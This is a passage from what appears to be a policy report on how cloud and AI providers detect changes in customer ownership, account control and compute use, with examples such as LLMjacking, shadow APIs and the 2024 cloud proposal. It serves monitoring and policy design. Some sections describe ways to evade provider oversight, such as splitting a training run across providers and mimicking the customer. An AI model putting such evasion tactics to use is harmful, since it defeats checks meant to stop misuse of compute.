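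Treating a majority holding as full ownership can overstate an investor's influence, particularly with funds. Investors in a fund often have no say in what it buys or how it votes, because a manager decides. P might put up 60 percent of F's money and still have no influence over X beyond its own 15 percent stake. For that reason, the test in EU law also covers who can influence a fund's investment policy. A provider that sees 55 percent on an ownership chart should find out who manages the fund before concluding that the account is controlled from Shanghai.

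A provider can sensibly define a change of ownership as material if it changes the result of any test that applies to the account. P's purchase, which raised its stake from 45 to 60 percent, is material. A further purchase from 60 to 80 percent is larger but not material, because multiplication gives 47 percent, the other method still gives 55, and P already had control. The definition also covers cases where no shares change hands, such as when OFAC puts an existing owner on its list.

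### How a provider finds out

X's own share register shows 15 percent for P and 40 percent for F before and after the purchase, so the provider would see no change even if it checked that register every day.

The earliest warning can come from the customer. A contract can require the customer to report a sale before the deal closes, which matters under the remote access rule because an operator may need a license before it serves the new owner. This works only if the customer is honest and knows about the change. If a dishonest customer breaks the contract, the clause only gives the provider grounds to close the account later. X might be honest and still report nothing, because nobody has to tell a company that one of its shareholders has a new majority investor.

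It is safer for the clause to require notice when beneficial owners are removed as well as added, and when the parent company or its headquarters changes. In the 2024 proposal, § 7.302(f) would require providers to have procedures for making customers report when they add beneficial owners. The certification form in § 7.304, which providers would file with the department, is broader and covers their procedures for any change of ownership, "such as adding or removing beneficial owners". Suppose a publicly traded company buys Larkmoor. The two founders cease to be beneficial owners, and perhaps nobody replaces them, since no individual owns 25 percent of the buyer. A clause that mentioned only additions might then produce no notice, although control of Larkmoor had changed completely, unless Larkmoor counted the buyer's chief executive as someone with substantial control.

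The proposal would require periodic confirmation in some form, meaning that the provider asks the customer again about its ownership. The provider's wider procedure would set how often. If the provider sends a form once a year and sales are spread evenly over the year, it learns of a sale six months late on average and up to twelve months late at worst. The form usually fails because someone in accounts ticks "no change" out of habit, since that was last year's answer. A chart showing the percentage owned at each level takes the customer longer, but it can't be completed by habit, and the provider can compare it with the previous one. Even then, X's chart would be right only if F had kept X informed.

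List screening is faster. Software can compare every name in a provider's files with the sanctions and export lists each night, so it can find a newly listed owner within a day. But it can check only the names the provider holds. If the file on X contains X and its directors but not P, the search will find no match. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged a related problem when it wrote the Affiliates Rule. The government's Consolidated Screening List contains only officially listed companies, so it would not show the subsidiaries that the rule added. A search can also miss a Chinese or Russian name that has several English spellings.

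Commercial databases fill part of the gap. Data companies collect register entries, stock-exchange filings and news reports, link them into ownership trees, and sometimes calculate the 50 percent tests for their clients. These databases are the method most likely to detect P's purchase, provided that F files its ownership somewhere and the provider has put F on its watch list. The delay is that of the slowest source in the chain, plus the time the data company takes to update. Private funds may file nothing useful. The Federal Register text acknowledges that checking is harder when a listed company is privately held and little about its structure is public. Clients also need to know whether the provider calculates the percentage by multiplying stakes along the ownership chain, because 39 and 55 percent lead to different decisions about X.

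A provider can also find signs of a takeover in its own records. The buyer's finance department often starts paying the bills, a new person signs the contract renewal, or the administrators' email addresses change to the parent company's domain. The provider's systems record these changes on the day they happen, but that may be weeks or months after the sale. If the buyer leaves everything alone, like Larkmoor's holding company, they may never happen. False alarms are common, since companies that haven't been sold also hire new finance directors and outsource their accounting. A new administrator may also mean that a different organization is using the account while its ownership is unchanged, which is a separate problem.

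### What the registers show

The United States now has almost no official register of beneficial owners to check. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owns and controls them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), a release of August 11, announced a final rule that permanently exempts US companies and US persons. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, will also delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

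Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) puts the share of businesses now exempt at 99.9 percent. The states want the court to strike down the August rule and the interim rule that preceded it. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they also argue that deleting the data would break federal rules on keeping records. If they win, cloud providers will benefit only indirectly, because they could not search the database, which was for government agencies and for banks checking their customers.

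Europe's registers hold more information, and from July 10, 2027, they should use a common form. According to *UBO & transparency register* (2026), a guide to "ultimate beneficial owners" by the law firm Baker McKenzie, companies will have to file the full chain of ownership, the percentage at every level, and the identity of anyone a shareholder is fronting for. The 25 percent ownership threshold may drop to 15 percent in high-risk sectors. Companies must report any change within 28 days and review their information every year. X's entry should therefore show P's share of F going from 45 to 60 percent, if X finds out about it. Some companies from outside the EU will also have to register, for instance when they open an account with a European bank.

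A cloud provider may not be allowed to read the entry. Banks, notaries and others with anti-money-laundering duties get access when they check customers. Journalists and civil society groups working on money laundering are presumed to have a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering, its underlying crimes or terrorist financing. Anyone else must show that they have one. A provider that wants to know whether its customer has a parent company in Shanghai would have to fit its request into one of these categories, and an official might reasonably question whether renting chips is connected to money laundering.

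If the official is persuaded, the timing is tolerable. Since November 10, 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer a first request and may take 12 more. If a company reported a sale on the last permitted day, a provider would see the change about 44 days after the sale, or 60 with the extension. The applicant then gets a certificate valid for three years, and later requests take at most seven working days, which would cut the total to about 37 days. These figures assume that the provider asks at the right moment and that the country's access system is running. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states, including France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, because they had missed deadlines for the access rules or failed to notify it of their changes. They had until November 25 to reply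 and meet these obligations.

In 2018, the EU opened beneficial-owner registers to everyone, but in November 2022 its Court of Justice struck that down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The court took a similar view of shareholder lists this year in a case from Latvia, where 17 minority shareholders objected to a law that put their names, identification numbers and holdings online for anyone to download in bulk. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued on September 3, holds that EU law bars publishing such data online without conditions such as a legitimate interest. Latvia had one of the most useful systems for outsiders. Small stakes will become harder to find, such as P's direct 15 percent in X, which a beneficial-owner register with a 25 percent threshold might not show separately.

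The registers were useful while they were open. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how campaigners used Slovakia's register in 2018 to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. If a customer operates in several countries, a provider could likewise check registers outside the country where the customer is incorporated. In Luxembourg, the year after the register opened was the first in which more companies disappeared from the books than were added. Some owners presumably closed their companies to avoid being named, though the figures don't show how many.

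### Companies made to hide their owners

Registers and customer forms are both limited to what someone was willing to declare. *Global Shell Games*, first published in 2012 by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how hard it is to get a company that conceals its owner. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. Under international standards, such firms should verify who the client is. The researchers recorded which firms replied and what identification they asked for in each reply.

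Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers varied the emails at random. Mentioning the international standards had no effect, even when the email also mentioned penalties for breaking them. When the supposed client offered extra money for secrecy, demands for certified documents fell sharply. Fewer firms answered emails from a supposed government-procurement consultant in a country known for corruption, but those that did were less likely to insist on certified documents than with an ordinary client.

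Firms in tax havens followed the standards better than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. On this evidence, a Delaware company is more likely than a Cayman Islands company to have no reliable record of its owner, even though a cloud provider might be inclined to check the Cayman Islands company more closely.

The experiments are over a decade old, and the researchers stopped at exchanging emails, so a firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked later. They also studied the creation of companies, not the monitoring of customers. Still, they suggest that someone determined to hide behind a customer can buy the necessary paperwork. The provider would then receive a genuine certificate, a correctly completed form and the name of a person with no real interest in the business. That name would stay the same even if the hidden owner sold the business to someone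 else.

### Control without a majority

An investor that owns 20 percent of a customer can have more power than its share suggests, for example if it can veto the annual budget. The 50 percent tests and the ownership half of the 25 percent test don't account for that power. It is unclear whether a veto amounts to "substantial control" under the 2024 proposal. The EU defines control as the power to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. This definition fits a veto poorly, because a veto lets an investor block decisions but not impose them.

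Whether an investor's veto counts as control of a customer should depend on what the investor can block. Venture investors routinely get vetoes over issuing new shares or selling the company, and if every one of these counted, most start-ups would be treated as changing owners with each round of funding. But an investor can influence what the account does if it can block the appointment of a chief executive until it gets the one it wants, or refuse any computing budget that leaves out its own project. These powers are in private agreements between shareholders, so lists and databases are unlikely to reveal them, and the provider would have to ask for the agreement. In the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated significant minority stakes and overlapping boards as red flags that call for more checking. That approach seems about right for cloud providers too. A 20 percent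 stake with a veto is a reason to read the agreement, but only sometimes a reason to treat the customer as having a new owner.

Small differences in wording can change how ownership rules apply to a joint venture. Suppose a German carmaker and a Shanghai company each own half of a firm that develops driving software. If the Shanghai company is a blocked person, OFAC's rule applies, because 50 percent is enough. Anthropic's threshold is "more than" 50 percent, so the result depends on whether the Shanghai company's half gives it control. Under the remote access rule, it isn't clear which company is the ultimate parent, or whether there is one. If the German carmaker then transferred a single share to the Shanghai company, Anthropic's limit would apply too, and the Shanghai company would probably be the ultimate parent.

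Checking only the largest owner is also not enough. In an example from the Bureau's Affiliates Rule, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of a third, which together reach the 50 percent limit. The smaller owner could have bought its 15 percent from an unlisted shareholder the week before. A provider that recorded only the 35 percent owner would have missed the purchase that brought the total to the limit.

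### A founder who moves

A customer's status under an ownership test can also change when an owner moves to another country. In the 2024 proposal, a "U.S. person" includes citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States. If a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the identification rules don't apply to its account. A company registered in Delaware and owned by a French founder living in Boston on a temporary visa would therefore be exempt. If she moved back to Lyon, she would become a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider would have to record her details and verify her identity. The proposal's duty to give notice when an owner is "added" does not obviously cover her move, since her shareholding has not changed. An American citizen who moved from Boston to Shanghai would remain a US person.

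For the remote access rule, neither move matters unless the company's headquarters moves with the founder, which may be hard to determine in a three-person company. If the founder runs the business from an apartment in Shanghai and the registered office in Delaware is only a mailbox, the provider may have a Chinese customer despite the Delaware registration. Log-in records would show the new location within a day, but they would look much the same if the founder were on a long visit to family. The provider would learn more by asking where the company is now managed than by checking the share register again.

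### When the buyer is a competitor

A provider may also react to a takeover for reasons unrelated to misuse. In the spring of 2025, news organizations reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, whose programming tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In early June, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to the models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

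None of the tests above would have justified a restriction. OpenAI is an American company, was not under sanctions, and had powerful models of its own, so owning Windsurf would hardly have given it dangerous abilities it lacked. Anthropic also acted before the purchase had happened, and the deal collapsed in July. Google then hired Mohan and several colleagues and paid about $2.4 billion, largely for a license to Windsurf's technology, without taking a stake. Days later, another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access.

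Anthropic was free to choose its customers, and many companies would hesitate to supply a rival. But the case matters for safety monitoring because commercial decisions and safety checks rely on the same information about ownership. If customers expect that they may lose access for commercial reasons after reporting a merger, their lawyers will tell them to say nothing until the deal is signed, or later. A provider that wants early reports could promise in the contract to use them only for legal and safety checks, and to give a fixed period of notice if it ends the account for any other reason.

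A test based on share ownership would also have missed the change at Windsurf in the few days between its deal with Google and its acquisition by Cognition. The chief executive and some of the leading engineers had gone to Google, a competitor, but the shareholders were the same as the week before. A provider's own records would still have shown the departure of an account's main administrators the same day.

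## Accounts that change hands without a change of owner

A company can keep the same owners for ten years while strangers use its cloud account. Ownership tests can't detect this because no shares change hands. An account has had a change of control when a different person or organization decides what it does, regardless of who owns the customer. The buyout of Larkmoor Bio, the invented enzyme company, therefore wasn't a change of control, because the same people kept using the account. The company's leaked key let a stranger use the account with no change of owner.

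Two parties can also easily control an account at the same time. Larkmoor's scientists would go on summarizing papers while the stranger used the same key, so the provider would see two patterns of use mixed under one name and on one bill.

### How an account gets into other hands

Theft is the simplest way for an account to change hands, and the damage depends on what the thief has. Employees log in to an account's control panel with a password and usually a code from their phone. Their software uses an API key, a long password that it sends with every request, with no phone code. A thief with a key can run up charges but normally can't change the account's settings. A thief with an administrator's log-in can create more keys, rent chips, and lock the customer out by replacing the recovery email address and phone number.

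The first sign of a stolen key may be very small. Sysdig, the security company that coined the word "LLMjacking" for this kind of theft, says that in the first documented attacks, in mid-2024, intruders took cloud credentials from a system they had broken into, then checked which AI models the credentials could access. At Larkmoor, this check might appear as one tiny request to each of a dozen models the company never uses, all from an unfamiliar address. A Larkmoor programmer comparing models would leave much the same record, though probably from the office's address.

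Sharing starts with the customer's consent. Two colleagues use one log-in to avoid paying for a second, or Larkmoor lends its key to a university lab and never withdraws access. The provider may see two devices active at once, or log-ins from London at 9:00 and Singapore at 9:40, too close together for one person to have made the trip. But some companies route their employees' traffic through a single office abroad, so an employee who connects to the company network can appear to move to another country within a minute.

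A verified account is worth money to anyone who can't pass the provider's checks. The seller passes the checks honestly, then hands over the passwords. The buyer wants to keep the seller out, so the administrator, recovery details, device and payment card may all change within days. A founder who hands the account to a new head of IT causes some of the same changes, but the company normally keeps paying from the same bank.

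Social media accounts are already sold on open markets of this kind. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) describes Fameswap, a website where sellers prove that they control an account by posting a random code on its profile. It also offers to hold the payment during the sale for a 3 percent fee, with a minimum of $50. A YouTube channel keeps its underlying ID even if its name changes after a sale, so researchers can keep tracking it. A cloud provider can also follow an account through a sale, by comparing what the account did before and after the week in which its details changed.

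The victim of an account theft will eventually look at the bill and complain, but a sale has no victim to report it. If the provider phones the seller about the new payment card, the seller will say that everything is fine.

Some account holders keep their account and sell access to the model through it. The reseller sets up a server that accepts requests from paying users, attaches the reseller's own key and forwards them to the model. The provider sees one key, one server and perhaps one steady location, so checks on devices and locations find nothing unusual. The requests may still look unusual if they arrive at all hours, in several languages and on unrelated subjects. A provider that rents out chips lacks even that clue. The customer decides who can log in to the machine, and a new user may never use the provider's own log-in page.

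Providers also authorize some resellers. A firm in Jakarta might buy computing power in bulk, add support in Indonesian and invoices in rupiah, and rent it to a hundred companies, one of which might rent it out again. All of this can be lawful, but the provider may know no more about the final users than it would with an unauthorized reseller.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
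|---|---|---|
| New device or location | Theft, sharing or sale | Travel, a new laptop, a company network with its exit abroad |
| New administrator or recovery details | Theft of an administrator's log-in, or sale | Staff turnover, a new contractor |
| New source of payment | Sale | An expired card, a new bank, outsourced accounting |
| Many unrelated users behind one key | Resale, or a key that has leaked widely | An app with thousands of users, a shared corporate network |
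| Activity in new regions or at new hours | Theft or resale | A new office, a job that runs overnight |

Most of these signals mean little alone, but they are more informative together if no single ordinary event would explain them all. A business trip could explain a new laptop in a new city, but not a new laptop, a new recovery phone and a prepaid card all on the same night. A hurried replacement of the only administrator might explain that combination.

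Resale is particularly hard to detect because legitimate customers may also send many people's requests through one key. A travel company with a chatbot sends thousands of strangers' questions this way, as it told the provider it would. The provider therefore has to compare the traffic with the customer's stated business. Thousands of users asking about flights would be normal for the travel company but strange for Larkmoor, which has twelve employees.

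Thieves who know about these checks try to resemble the customer by keeping their use modest or appearing to be in the right country, so signals based on location and device work best against careless thieves. The Department of Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal would require providers of rented computers to record foreign customers' card numbers, account numbers or cryptocurrency wallet addresses, as well as details of each log-in, which would at least give providers records to compare. Its red flags also included warnings from customers, police and victims of identity theft, which can reveal a takeover that the provider's own records don't.

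### The trade in stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen access to AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, and selling that access to others. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the business. Claims Journal (2025) reported on February 27 that Microsoft had identified hackers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as part of a network it calls Storm-2139.

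Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a method similar to what happened at Larkmoor. Members of the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter the accounts, and altered what the AI services would do. They then resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. A cloud provider that looked only at the images would find the users, but the accounts belonged to companies that had leaked their keys.

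These are Microsoft's accusations in a civil case, and a preliminary injunction is not a final judgment. The size of the network is also uncertain. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers alleging that a proxy, a server that forwards requests, had more than 3,500 users, but suspected members were emailing the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

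Security researchers have since tried to measure the trade. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* puts the average at 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel also traced a supply chain in which criminals searched for exposed AI servers, tested whether the access worked, and sold it. The total shows how quickly an exposed server attracts attention, but nobody can convert it into a number of stolen accounts, because one attacker can make thousands of attempts and no real customer lost money to attacks on decoys.

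Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (November 2, 2026) gives a more direct view of the damage because it draws on cases that Google's incident responders handled. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that some victims had fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and that some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, a provider that compares usage with past bills every 24 hours could miss the whole amount before its first alert, while one that compares hourly would miss about $4,200. These victims' losses are probably larger than those of a typical victim because they had called for help.

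Google also described a service called Jet Night, which sells "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes the service can offer that price only because it runs on stolen keys. One day's fraudulent charges of $100,000 would equal a month's fees from nearly 1,700 subscribers. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker using stolen keys to supply Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. If Larkmoor normally made 300 calls each working day, that many calls would take it more than six years. A busy shopping site might make 17 calls a second all afternoon, so the rate is suspicious only if it is unusual for that customer.

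Heaton uses Google's term "LLM mixers" for services that pool keys in this way. Pooling makes monitoring harder, because a service with 100 stolen keys could send only 1 percent of its traffic through each victim's account. Pooling also makes the service unreliable. Jet Night admitted on its public channel that it had outages, and Google thinks they occur when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys.

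The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked resold access to attacks on other organizations. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, the agency warns of a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. The attackers combine software built for testing a company's defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (NCSC, quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The effects ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems.

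The NCSC named no resellers and did not say how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models, which they can run on their own machines without an account at any AI company. Its warning is good evidence that attackers use resold access, but providers can't use it to estimate how many attacks they would prevent by closing resellers' accounts. Attackers may also use AI to get into more AI accounts. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that attackers with AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, and that key may well open an AI account.

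### Who buys resold access

Many buyers aren't criminals. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to leading models through their own keys, ignore the developers' regional restrictions and don't disclose where the access comes from. They began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences, all with public code. Of the 92 that used language models over the internet, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers.

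Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where they couldn't buy the models directly. They were presumably trying to finish a paper, but their requests would have seemed to the provider to come from the reseller. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. A provider that closed a reseller's account would have trouble recognizing the owner's next one.

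The services also cheated their customers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three of the services, using questions whose answers tend to differ between models. Eleven failed to match the advertised model. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. Some resellers provide no model at all. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found a notable increase in scams after January 2026. These were generally offers to resell access to Anthropic's Claude that the sellers didn't have.

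This matters when estimating how many hidden users an AI company has. A reseller with 3,500 subscribers might send half of their requests to a cheaper model elsewhere, or might have no access to the advertised model. Its subscriber count is therefore an upper limit, perhaps a very loose one, on the number of people who reach that model through it.

### Why resellers are the hardest case

An honest reseller sets off nearly all the signals in the table every day, because its users are unrelated to one another, appear in new places and work at all hours. The provider knows who the reseller is but not who is using the computing power.

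Suppose the Jakarta firm rents 1,000 H100 chips from a data center in Malaysia. In January, a hundred Indonesian companies use ten chips each. By June, most of them have left and a company from Shanghai uses 800. The data center's operator still sees 1,000 chips in use, the same bank account and the same administrator. The remote access rule also covers indirect access, and 800 H100s are over its threshold, so the operator may need a license because of a customer it doesn't know about.

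If the data center asks who is using the chips, the Jakarta firm can answer only for its own customers. One of these may be another reseller, which has no contract with the data center and no duty to reply. Every extra firm in the chain adds a delay and another chance for someone to refuse or lie.

Resellers also have a reason not to ask for too much information, since they earn money from every customer they accept. The company-formation firms in *Global Shell Games* had the same incentive, and many asked for little.

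### The reseller rule in the 2024 proposal

Section 7.303 of the 2024 cloud proposal, which is not in force, would make the American provider responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller would have to keep its own written program for identifying customers, with largely the same checks as the provider's. The provider would certify these programs to the Department of Commerce every year and have ten calendar days to hand one over on request.

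A provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller was neglecting its program or making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use. It would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Suppose a provider discovers on May 1 that a reseller has stopped checking passports and gives it a month to start again. If the provider learns on June 1 that nothing has changed, it would have to end the contract by July 1. But the proposal sets no deadline for the reseller to fix the problem, so it isn't clear whether the provider could allow six months or should have begun closing the account on May 1.

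The drafting is also unclear about what must happen after a customer signs up. Paragraph (b) of § 7.303 requires the reseller's program to include periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate. Paragraph (e), which deals with failures, requires the provider to ensure compliance with a list of requirements that omits those checks. A reseller could argue that it must identify its customers only once and that its provider has no duty to make it check again.

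The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and hosting companies, objected that providers don't have the information the rule assumes. It told the department that when a reseller signs the contract and collects the money, the company that owns the machines may have no reason to hold the user's contact and payment details. Resellers guard their customer lists as valuable property, and the Coalition said that having to share them with a supplier would do serious commercial harm. A supplier with the list could offer the same customers a lower price.

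The objection is partly right, because section 7.303 doesn't obviously require a reseller to give the provider its customer list. The annual certification covers the reseller's procedures, its number of customers and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it couldn't verify, so the reseller could keep the names to itself. But this leaves the provider responsible for work it can't see, and the reseller's staff can ignore even an excellent written program. Evidence of failure would then tend to come from outsiders, such as the police or the victim of an attack.

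A contract could require the reseller to give each user a permanent code, without revealing any names, and attach it to that user's machines or requests. The Malaysian data center could then see user 41 grow from zero chips to 800 and ask the Jakarta firm about that user. This works only if the reseller is honest, since it could spread one user over 80 codes.

The Coalition also complained that the proposal doesn't make clear who counts as a reseller. A company that rents servers, builds an app on them and sells the app is arguably selling something new. The Coalition wanted the term to cover only those authorized to resell the provider's own product. That would be simpler for honest businesses, but it would leave out anyone who sells access in secret. The proposal also doesn't cover hosted models, so it wouldn't apply to a service like Jet Night.

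### Restricted chips through a middleman

The best-known case of this kind involves Shenzhen University. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a commentary in Issues by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, says that the university, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through AWS. US export controls barred the sale of both chips to China. The commentary says the arrangement became known only because Reuters reporters read through Chinese procurement documents.

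Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account through a Chinese intermediary. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that would buy 7,000 chip-hours, enough to run eight chips for about five weeks. Neither monitoring for unusually large customers nor the remote access rule's threshold would have flagged an account this small.

The documents are good evidence of a purchase, but they don't show what the university computed or whether AWS knew who was behind the intermediary. They also don't show that anyone broke the law, given the government's published position on cloud computing at the time. The commentary says that Chinese organizations have exploited this gap to undermine export controls. That may well be true, but the university is the only example it gives.

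Other reports rest on evidence that is harder to check. In 2023, the Financial Times reported, citing two employees, that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to A100 chips. Employees are in a position to know, but readers can't examine their account as they can a procurement document.

Section 7.303 might have produced a record of the Shenzhen University purchase if the intermediary counted as a foreign reseller. The intermediary would have had to write down and verify the university's name. But it could have kept the name in its own files, and AWS would have seen only that the total number of customers on the annual form had gone up by one.

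## Changes in how rented computing power is used

The work done on an account can change in amount, type or purpose even if its owners and users stay the same. At Larkmoor, the amount would change if the scientists rented 2,000 chips instead of eight. The type would change if they stopped running a finished protein model and began training a new one. The purpose would change if they used the same chips and software to design toxins instead of enzymes.

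A provider that rents out chips can see from its billing records, usually within hours, that a customer has changed how much computing power it uses. The provider can often recognize a change in the type of computation from power draw, network traffic and chip readings, but it will make mistakes, and a customer can deliberately cause more of them. It cannot tell from billing records or technical readings whether the customer's purpose has changed.

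### Counting the work

The amount of computing a job uses is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its top speed that a chip actually reaches, which is below 1 because chips wait for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If a customer runs 1,024 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilization, the total is

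1,024 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 1 percent of 10^26 FLOP, the common threshold for frontier training.

The provider knows from its bills which chips were rented and for how many seconds, and it knows their peak speed from the manufacturer, so utilization is the main uncertainty. Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates, which assume a typical utilization, from empirical ones, which use readings of how busy the chips were. The same bill would correspond to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 percent utilization and about 1.6 × 10^24 at 60 percent. If the customer reserved the machines and left them idle, it would have performed almost no operations. A customer could also double its operations for the same bill by switching to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast.

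Specialists' estimates differ. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 percent utilization, which agrees with the formula. Heim and colleagues' later estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days assumes 34 percent utilization and requires nearly twice as many chip-hours. Applied to those figures, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Larkmoor's month with 2,000 chips would be about 2 percent of a frontier run by the formula, but 1 percent by the later estimate.

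A provider that only wants to detect a change can avoid these assumptions by comparing chip-hours month to month. It still has to watch for customers moving to newer chips, because a chip that is twice as fast does twice the work in the same number of hours.

A customer's total computing use is also an upper limit on the size of any one job. Developers test designs before settling on one, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final training took. A customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

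### Total work and capacity

The remote access rule limits computing capacity, measured in TPP, rather than total work. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (roughly 989 trillion operations a second multiplied by 16 bits), so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals the capacity of about 758 H100s.

| Customer | H100s | Time | Capacity (TPP) | Total at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long rental | 700 | 365 days | 11.1 million | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
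| Month-long rental | 1,024 | 30 days | 16.2 million | 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Larkmoor's big month | 2,000 | 30 days | 31.7 million | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Frontier training run | 48,000 | 60 days | 760 million | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only the customer with 700 chips is under the limit. Capacity matters more for running thousands of copies of a finished model at once, for example in a cyberattack. The total matters more for training, since a developer can train on fewer chips for longer. A provider can calculate both from the same billing records, and if it tracks only one, it can miss a large change in the other.

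### Warnings before a threshold

Egan and Heim suggest that providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before passing the full identity checks, the provider would cut off its access.

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a customer running 48,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach 50 percent of the threshold after about 30 days, 80 percent after 49 days and 100 percent after 61 days. A warning at 80 percent would give the provider 12 days to act. A customer running 5,000 H100s at the same utilization would take 585 days to reach the threshold, and the same warning would give the provider 117 days. It would therefore help to calculate the date the customer is expected to reach the threshold, as well as the percentage used so far.

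Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less computing power and the few frontier developers plan from the start to exceed it. The provider's sales staff would also know about the largest orders. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $350 million. The warnings are most useful for a customer that grows gradually, perhaps by adding a few hundred chips a month, without placing any single order large enough for sales staff to notice.

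### Splitting the work between providers

A customer can avoid these warnings by using several providers. Suppose it rents 48,000 H100s from one provider for three weeks, copies the half-trained model to another for three more, and finishes at a third. The whole run takes just over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but each provider counts only about 34 percent of it, so none gets the 50 percent warning. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. Each provider could then see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in two months, even though it left after three weeks.

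The customer could also use all three providers at once. Each site would train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites would combine their results from time to time. This used to require very fast connections, but developers have found methods that need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the interval further to hide the pattern of transfers. A provider might still notice large transfers to the same few internet addresses, but would struggle to interpret them without information from the other providers. According to the paper, it is uncertain how often anyone will try this.

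Splitting a rental among operators can also defeat a capacity limit. A Shanghai company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators in Malaysia. It would have 2,100 chips, but presumably no operator would be over the limit, because their data centers aren't linked.

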